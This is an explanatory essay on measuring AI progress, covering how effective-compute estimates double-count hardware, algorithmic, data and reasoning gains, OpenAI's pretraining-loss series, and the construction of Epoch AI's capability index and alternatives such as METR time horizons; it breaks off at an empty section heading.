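
Growth rates for chips leave out how well developers use them. Effective compute includes this, but it is the product of three factors, and it is easy to count the same improvement in two of them.

### How a twofold gain becomes fourfold

For training a model:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the number of operations the chips perform. The third is the number of operations an older method would have needed for the same result, divided by the number the current method needs. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying that by the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated gives 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute,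 or a doubling every 2.4 months.

Because the factors multiply, a gain that an analyst enters in two of them is squared. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on training, and in the first year a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations. In the second year the developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, and a dollar buys twice as many. The lower precision doesn't make the model worse, so effective compute has doubled. But an analyst comparing training bills also finds that the first year's performance now costs half as much, and records a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

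| | Spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain entered once | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gain entered twice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The apparent doubling time falls from 12 months to 6. To avoid this, the analyst has to measure algorithmic efficiency in operations, not in dollars or hours. The 8-bit run needed as many operations as the 16-bit run, so its algorithmic efficiency is 1. If 8-bit precision had hurt the model's performance and the developer had needed 10% more operations to compensate, its algorithmic efficiency would be 0.91, and effective compute would have grown 1.8-fold.

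Hardware gains and algorithmic gains are hard to separate in practice. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight H100s as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, or 4.4% per step on average. According to METR (2026), the contributions include new architectures, better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and new kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. Architectures and optimizers can reduce the number of operations, whereas kernels often let the chip do the same operations in less time. An analyst whose hardware factor comes from peak ratings can credit kernels to algorithms, because peak ratings don't depend on how busy the chip is. If the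 hardware factor is delivered operations per dollar, it already includes the gains from kernels, and crediting them to algorithms as well would count them twice.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Researchers fix a level of performance and estimate how much training compute models from different dates need to reach it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, a 2024 study estimated a 22,000-fold fall between 2012 and 2023. That study used the results of 231 models and is summarized in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Newer models in such data are usually also larger, so it is difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Whitfill argued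 in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing models built in the same way. They took each model's capability C from a scale based on many benchmarks and assumed that:

C = k × ln F + b

Here F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Within a family of models that share methods and data but differ in size, b is constant, so the slope of the line gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, the researchers could calculate b for every other model from its capability and compute. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, ln F then has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168 each year:

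yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

Since k is in the exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate also depends on the choice of frontier, rising to ninefold when they followed the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability.

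*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to economists' measure of productivity, the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. Anything the analyst leaves out of F therefore ends up in b and looks like better methods.

An efficiency trend estimated in this way also can't be combined with the capability trend it came from. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Fivefold growth in compute explains 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, and better methods explain about 0.30. Adding 0.30 to the 0.55 for algorithmic progress therefore counts the methods twice. The error looks worse in effective compute, where a rise of 0.55 units corresponds to 26-fold growth (e^(0.55 / 0.168)) and multiplying by the efficiency gain again makes it 155-fold. The close fit between effective compute and capability doesn't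 support the sixfold estimate either, since the researchers calculated b to make the two fit.

### Data, stronger models and longer answers

The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that AI models have improved mainly through more and better data, for which developers pay experts billions of dollars a year. Published measurements of the effect vary. One 2024 study claimed that its dataset made training ten times as efficient, but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Better data counts as algorithmic efficiency in the method above because it lets a model reach the same level with less compute.

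A gain is counted twice when its cost is included in compute spending and its effect is included in efficiency. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on chips in each of two years, plus $50 million on expert-written data in the second, and the data halves the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute has doubled. An analyst who counts the whole budget as compute spending would calculate threefold growth (1.5 × 2), even though the extra $50 million bought no computing operations.

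Developers also use compute to make data. In reinforcement learning, as Dwarkesh describes it, a model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the attempts that succeeded. If F covers only the pretraining run, it leaves out the compute for those attempts, and the benefit of that compute is counted as better methods.

Gains can also be counted twice when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the new one takes 1 × 10²⁵, but reaches a level that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ without help. The new model is three times as efficient if only its own run is counted, but the two runs together took 6 × 10²⁵, twice as much as training the new model directly. The threefold gain fairly describes the compute needed for one more such model once the stronger one exists. But a total for the whole industry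 already includes the stronger model's run, so applying the gain to that total would count part of the run twice. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained in this way from their data.

Reasoning models move computation from training to answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with much more compute per answer. The net saving depends on how many answers people want. Suppose a reasoning model takes 10²⁵ operations to train and 10¹⁶ per answer, while an equally capable model without reasoning takes 10²⁶ to train and 10¹⁵ per answer. The reasoning model then uses less compute in total only if people want fewer than 10¹⁰ answers.

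| Number of answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Saving from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ | 10-fold |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10.1 × 10²⁵ | 5-fold |
| 10 billion | 11 × 10²⁵ | 11 × 10²⁵ | none |

(The example ignores that a larger model would also use more compute per answer, which favors reasoning.) An index that multiplies all the compute in use by a training-only efficiency factor would count the longer answers twice, once as operations and again as a tenfold gain.

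The reasoning gain is difficult to estimate on its own. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers increased the compute used for answering, used more reinforcement learning and had models produce reasoning text. Progress sped up at about that time on most of the paper's measures, but not on one based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The tenfold figure may therefore be too high for some kinds of task.

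### Gains that grow with scale

The evidence that some gains depend on scale comes from experiments with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers first replaced the modern components of a Transformer, the design behind current language models, one at a time with older ones. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. The benefits of the improvements partly overlap, so multiplying them counts some of the benefit more than once.

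The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. To reach a loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach 2.5, which is harder, it needed 29 times less. They extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (all other changes) = about 3,400

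At the small scale of the experiments, all the improvements measured in them or found in the literature gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate was therefore probably unavailable to anyone training a small model.

The extrapolation runs from around 10¹⁶ operations to 10²², and the exact multipliers are sensitive to how the LSTM scales. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The first two changes still account for most of the gain in logarithmic terms when the measured difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested for the same effect and reported it as negligible, because the parameters that would have captured it were only around 0.001 to 0.01. The experiments are better evidence on this point because they vary design and size separately, while both changed together in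 the historical record.

Whether there seems to be any progress can depend on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers keep using one current design, a Transformer that activates only part of its parameters for each token, and train it with more compute every year. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, even though the design hasn't changed. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so growth is zero.

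The 63% comes from growth in compute. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain proportional to compute to the power 0.35 would rise by about 63% a year. Multiplying 4.1 by 1.63 gives 6.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute. This is correct as the growth in the compute an LSTM would have needed, but wrong as a measure of two separate sources of progress, because the extra compute counts once directly and again through the efficiency it makes possible. If compute stopped growing, the efficiency gain would stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works through an extreme case, in which even a sudden leap in algorithm quality brings limited gains until developers have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

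### Loss on a fixed text

Researchers can use loss instead of benchmarks to track pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of 2.1.

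In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the company's losses on a text it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

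The ratio of seven depends heavily on the first line, which averages two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 within about a year, at least half the 2026 rate. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the first line's rate but only a quarter of the second's. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. The 2026 improvement is large under any of these explanations, but it could be a burst rather than a new steady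 rate.

Converting loss to effective compute requires another assumption. Loss usually follows a curve of this form:

loss = floor + a × (effective compute)^(−α)

The floor is the part of the text that no model could predict, and OpenAI doesn't know how high it is. The table uses an α of 0.1, close to what small-scale studies have found for other texts.

| Assumed floor | Extra effective compute from 0.9 to 0.8 | From 0.8 to 0.7 |
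|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 18-fold | 58-fold |
| 0.6 | 58-fold | 1,024-fold |

Equal reductions in loss therefore get harder to achieve, so if loss fell by the same amount each year, effective compute would be growing at an increasing rate. Calculating how quickly that rate increases requires knowing the loss floor.

### What OpenAI's own code can measure

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, so it can't easily leak into training data through rivals or websites. OpenAI also uses these numbers to judge its own pretraining. But a model can get better at predicting code just because its developer trained it on more code. OpenAI acknowledges that, because of their training data, GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. If OpenAI trains newer models on other parts of the same codebase, they may also learn its naming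 conventions and style. And if AI models wrote some of the test code, later models from the same company might find it unusually easy to predict. Results on a varied set of general texts would help rule out these explanations.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and it would not fairly test models from companies that write code differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider different companies' loss figures directly comparable.

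The unit may have changed even within OpenAI's series. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 10% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model would have an 11% higher loss per token (1.00 instead of 0.90), a larger change than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An uncorrected switch could hide real progress around 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

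Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set both companies' figures beside capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
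|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss, GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models and the other three are practically equal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Loss largely misses that gain, which is a serious gap in an overall measure of progress but an advantage for isolating pretraining, because longer answers can't affect the result.

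### Whether to use effective compute at all

Physical compute alone can badly misrepresent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. An index of training operations would give each of those models less than about a fifth of the value it gives Grok 4, an older model that took about 5 × 10²⁶. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes prefers loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

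McCandlish's figures are also subject to this risk because they describe single training runs. Some of the apparent efficiency may come from compute that Anthropic used elsewhere, for instance to generate data.

The main argument against effective compute is that its efficiency factor is very uncertain. Across the Llama families, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from 1-fold to 50-fold. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow between 5-fold and 250-fold, doubling every 5.2 months at the low end and every 1.5 months at the high end. Over a decade, the choice of reference method is also a problem, because hardly anyone would now train an LSTM.

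These objections matter less when an analyst compares two models of similar size and design, about a year apart, and knows how much compute went into each. Effective compute then estimates how much more compute the older recipe would have needed to match the newer model. For longer trends, it is better to publish the factors separately. The 30-fold yearly growth rate, for example, is the product of a factor of 5, which comes from estimates of many training runs, and a factor of 6, which depends on the slopes of three families of Llama models.

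## Building a capability index from many benchmarks

Compute and loss both miss much of what a model can do, so analysts also measure capability from test scores. But no single test can distinguish between models over a long enough period. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME competition problems, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91%. The test can't rank the models that came before GPT-4, because they would all have scored about zero. When Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up, the main limitation of its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

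### Linking tests through shared models

An analyst can compare two models that never took the same test if a third model took both of their tests. Suppose a score of 27% on either test puts a model 10 points below that test's difficulty on a common scale, and 73% puts it 10 points above.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

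Model B is 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new test is 20 points harder. Model A is 10 points below the old test's difficulty and Model C is 10 points above the new one's, so C is 40 points ahead of A.

The comparison depends on B. If B had scored 83% on the old test because its developer had trained it on similar questions, the new test would seem 26 points harder instead of 20, and C would appear 46 points ahead of A. When many models link the two tests, such errors partly cancel.

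Models that link two benchmarks are also of little use if their scores are close to 0% or 100%. In the data for an early version of the ECI, five models had scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. All five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS. These scores show that OTIS is much harder, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much harder. Most of that information has to come from tests of intermediate difficulty. The data had many gaps, as Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible combinations.

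### The ECI's formula

The ECI uses a standard curve from item response theory, the method that educational testers developed for comparing students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability rises. In the linking example, both tests had a slope of 0.1.

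Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the calculation is:

WeirdML: 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.37, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.37) = 59%

ARC-AGI: 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97) = 72%

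| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Although the two tests are equally difficult, the weaker model scores higher on WeirdML and the stronger one scores higher on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models more sharply when their capability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML separates them over a wider range. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope of a benchmark's score curve as a sign of how varied its tasks are, since a test that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow curve.

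The same curve explains why scores near the top are imprecise. If a benchmark's results typically miss the curve by a certain amount, the corresponding error in capability is roughly:

error in C = error in score / (α × p × (1 − p))

where p is the expected score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

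New benchmarks have the same problem at the bottom of the curve. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new test. With a slope of 0.1, the test's difficulty is 39 points above that model's capability. The gap would be 32 points if the score were 4%, or 19 points if the score were still 2% but the slope were 0.2. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimate improves as better models reach the middle of the curve.

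### Preparing the scores

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of those benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. It excludes benchmarks that rate models through head-to-head contests because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

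Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers would get 25%, so a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. Epoch AI also adjusts for known errors in a test. About 43% of the problems in the original version of FrontierMath's first three tiers were faulty, so the maximum score was 57%. GPT-5's 27% on that version would become 47%. This has little effect on GPT-5's estimated capability, because every other model's score on the test rises in the same proportion and the test's estimated difficulty falls.

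Developers often offer a model with several levels of thinking effort. Epoch AI takes the model's best result on each benchmark, so one model's ECI can combine scores from different settings. Epoch AI treats versions released on different days as separate models.

Under Epoch AI's current methodology, a model needs at least four adjusted scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index. (Epoch's list of benchmarks includes only the four-score minimum, not the range.) GPT-4's scores on GSM8K and OTIS, for example, don't count toward the four. Once a model qualifies, all its scores are used in the calculation.

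### The procedure since November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Álvarez and Barry of Epoch AI published *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. The updated method jointly estimates a probability distribution for each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

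The method has to specify how far real scores are likely to be from the curve. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. For a benchmark with noise level σ and an expected score of μ:

standard deviation of the score = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own σ, since some tests give noisier results than others. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999.

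The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a range so wide that they have almost no influence. For slope and noise, Epoch AI estimates from the data how much the values typically vary between benchmarks, which pulls the estimates for a benchmark with few scores toward the typical value. Without this, a few lucky results could make a new benchmark's curve look extremely steep. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute, so the analysts did not assume a rising trend in the ECI.

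A computer then draws thousands of sets of values that fit both the scores and the priors. In one draw, a model might be slightly more capable, and the benchmarks it took slightly harder, than in another. The published ECI is the average of all the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI accepts a fit only if it passes standard checks, including that four separate runs of the procedure agree closely.

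These steps weight the benchmarks without anyone choosing the weights. Near an expected score of 50%, the information a benchmark provides about capability is proportional to the square of α / σ. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI of 145. For a model with an ECI of 170, ARC-AGI would be almost saturated and would count much less than WeirdML. The weights therefore differ from model to model, unlike those in a price index with a fixed base period.

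### What changed from the least-squares fit

Earlier versions of the ECI followed Ho and colleagues in looking for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes with the smallest sum of squared errors.

| | Earlier fit | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each model | one best value | a distribution of plausible values |
| Expected size of errors | the same for every score | smaller near 0% and 100%, and different for each benchmark |
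| Restraint on extreme values | a penalty on large parameters | priors |
| 90% interval | from 500 refits to resampled data | from the draws |

Least squares assumes constant noise, so it gives a miss of 10 percentage points the same weight at every expected score. With the beta distribution and a σ of 0.1, a miss of 10 points is one standard deviation at an expected score of 50% but 2.3 standard deviations at 95%. High scores therefore carry more information than they did under least squares. The error in estimated capability at 95% is 2.3 times the error at 50%, compared with 5.3 times under constant noise. This weighting is reasonable if a model that should get 95% rarely gets 85%. But it also makes the index more sensitive to undetected faults in a nearly saturated test, since a few wrong answer keys can keep an excellent model at 95%.

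Epoch AI says it made the switch to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Some of the older intervals were very lopsided. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Qwen3-Max at 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so the upper limit exceeded GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

Models should be compared directly because their errors are often linked. Suppose that in three draws, one model gets 161, 163 and 165 and another gets 160, 162 and 164. The first model is ahead in every draw, but a reader who looks only at the intervals would call it a tie because they overlap almost completely. To find the probability that one model is better than another, an analyst should calculate the share of draws in which it is ahead, which requires the draws and not just the published intervals.

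### What the anchor models do

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, multiplied by α. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores the same. So would doubling them all and halving every slope. The scores therefore can't determine a zero or a unit, and analysts have to fix both by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI uses two models instead:

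ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, capability was 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula converts o3's capability to an ECI of 130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81), or 146.7. In September 2026, when the index included many more benchmarks, o3's ECI was 147.1.

Different anchors would stretch or shift the whole scale. If GPT-4 were set at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, Epoch AI's growth rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models would become 59 and 25. The first rate would still be 2.3 times the second.

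The growth rate in points per year can also change while the anchors stay the same. If new test results showed that the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 was 10% smaller than previously thought, it would still count as 20 points, so every other distance on the scale would grow by 11%. A growth rate of 14 points a year would become 15.6.

The two anchor models have no uncertainty in their ECI scores because Epoch AI rescales every draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. This shifts the uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities to the other models' scores. Suppose that in one draw Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.0, GPT-5 has 3.0 and a newer model has 4.0. The newer model's ECI is then 160. If Claude's raw capability is 1.2 in another draw and the other two are unchanged, the newer model's ECI rises to 161.1.

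Errors in the distance between the anchors matter more for models far from them. This is probably one reason the September interval was only 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, but 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. A narrow interval near an anchor means that the model's position relative to the anchor is well known, not that anyone has measured its ability unusually well.

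Each update refits the whole index, so Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results. A change in method can shift them more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 142.5 in an early version, which scored each thinking setting separately, and 146.9 in September 2026. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. An analyst who compared Fable 5's September score with Sonnet 4.5's early score would report a gap of 20 points, which is 28% too large. Both ends of a trend should therefore come from the same version of the index.

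*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary on a personal website, describes a version of the index that Anthropic builds from public and internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores may differ from Epoch AI's because its version includes benchmarks that the public index lacks. Any differences are likely to be largest for the strongest models, for which fewer benchmarks are still informative.

### Other ways to combine tests

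Several alternatives to the ECI also track capability over time, and they differ mainly in how they rank tasks by difficulty.

| Method | Unit | What determines difficulty or weight | Models that took different tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | points, set by two anchor models | AI models' scores | comparable if other models link the tests |
| Fixed weighted average | percent | weights that the analyst chooses | not comparable |
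| Time horizon | human working time | how long the tasks take people | comparable if people have timed the tasks |
| Several dimensions | one score per skill | AI models' scores and assumptions about the skills | comparable if tests of each skill overlap |

#### Fixed averages

The Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The average is easy to check, and a model's score doesn't change when another model enters the index. But every model has to be tested on every benchmark, because a model tested only on the easy half would get an inflated average.

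Averages also slow down as tests saturate. The table applies the ECI's formula to WeirdML and ARC-AGI and gives each half the weight.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Average | Gain in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% | 32% | |
| 150 | 59% | 72% | 66% | 34 points |
| 160 | 76% | 96% | 86% | 20 points |
| 170 | 88% | 99% | 94% | 8 points |

Capability rises by 10 points at each step, but the average makes progress appear to slow almost to a stop. The tests also influence the average unequally, even though they have equal weights. ARC-AGI accounts for 70% of the rise in the average between 140 and 150, but less than a quarter between 160 and 170.

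Replacing a saturated test creates a break in the series. Suppose a model scores 90%, 60% and 30% on three tests, for an average of 60%. If the analyst replaces the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 15%, its average falls to 35%. To compare years, the analyst has to run older models on the new test, though the oldest may all score zero, or publish the old and new series side by side for a while, which resembles the linking in a chained index.

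#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures a task's length by timing people doing it. METR then fits a curve of the same shape as the ECI's to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. If a model completes 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them 4 hours, its time horizon is one hour, which is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale.

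The main advantage of time horizons is that their unit, an hour of human work, means the same thing whichever models are in the data, whereas Epoch AI notes that the ECI measures how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. But timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, so time horizons cover fewer kinds of task. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the ECI for general capability because it uses much more, and more varied, data, while METR's measure mostly reflects success at longer coding tasks. Time horizons can also saturate. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

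In 2025, Ho and colleagues converted one scale into the other:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This conversion gives a time horizon of about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (C = 1.81) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of C, or 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI gave when the ECI launched. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units of C a year, so time horizons would have doubled about every 4 months. The conversion describes the models of that time and may not hold for later ones. METR's results are now one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures are no longer fully independent.

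*General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the steady rise of the ECI and the exponential rise of time horizons are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The mathematics supports this. Suppose an analyst replaces each ECI score with F, a number that doubles every 5 ECI points, and converts each benchmark's difficulty to a number G in the same way. The ECI's formula then becomes:

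expected score = F^a / (F^a + G^a)

Here a is the benchmark's slope on the new scale, equal to 5α / ln 2. Every expected score is the same as before, so we can't use the data to choose between the scales. But a gain of 14 points a year on the old scale becomes sevenfold growth a year on the new one. F doesn't provide a true doubling time for capability either, because the analyst could just as well have made F double every 10 points.

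The essay concludes that no available scale truly measures capability. It compares ECI points to IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. That is a good reason not to treat "linear progress" as a discovery about AI. A change in the growth rate is stronger evidence, but it depends partly on the scale, because a series that rises steadily in ECI points would speed up on the scale of F. The choice of scale doesn't affect the order of the models.

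#### Several dimensions

All the scales so far rely on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but make the assumption for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. People differ from AI models more than these models differ from each other. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the reverse, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups.

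A scale with two dimensions gives each model two capabilities and each benchmark a weight for each of them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁ × C₁ + α₂ × C₂ − D)))

Suppose one model has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in vision, and another has 1 in coding and 3 in vision. On a pure coding test with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 2, the first model's expected score is 73% and the second's is 27%. If a single scale put both models at 2, the expected score would be 50% for each.

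The extra detail requires more data. With Ho and colleagues' 179 models and 38 benchmarks, a one-dimensional scale has 255 unknowns and about five scores to estimate each. A four-dimensional scale would have 906 unknowns and only 1.5 scores for each. The dimensions are also ambiguous. The analyst could describe the same two models by their total ability (4 and 4) and how far they lean toward coding (2 and −2), adjust the benchmarks' weights, and get identical predictions. Deciding which description is right requires further assumptions, for example that certain tests measure only coding.

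Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a simpler compromise, with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. The cybersecurity version also adds tests that are not in the general index. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. This method needs fewer results than a full scale with several dimensions because the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are already known. But those values come from a fit that assumed one general ability, so they can be wrong for a field in which models' strengths differ greatly.

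Anyone who wants a single growth rate from several dimensions has to combine them again. If scores rise by 20 points a year in coding and 5 in vision, equal weights give 12.5 points a year, while a weight of 80% on coding gives 17.

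## How capability indices become distorted

### Overlapping tests

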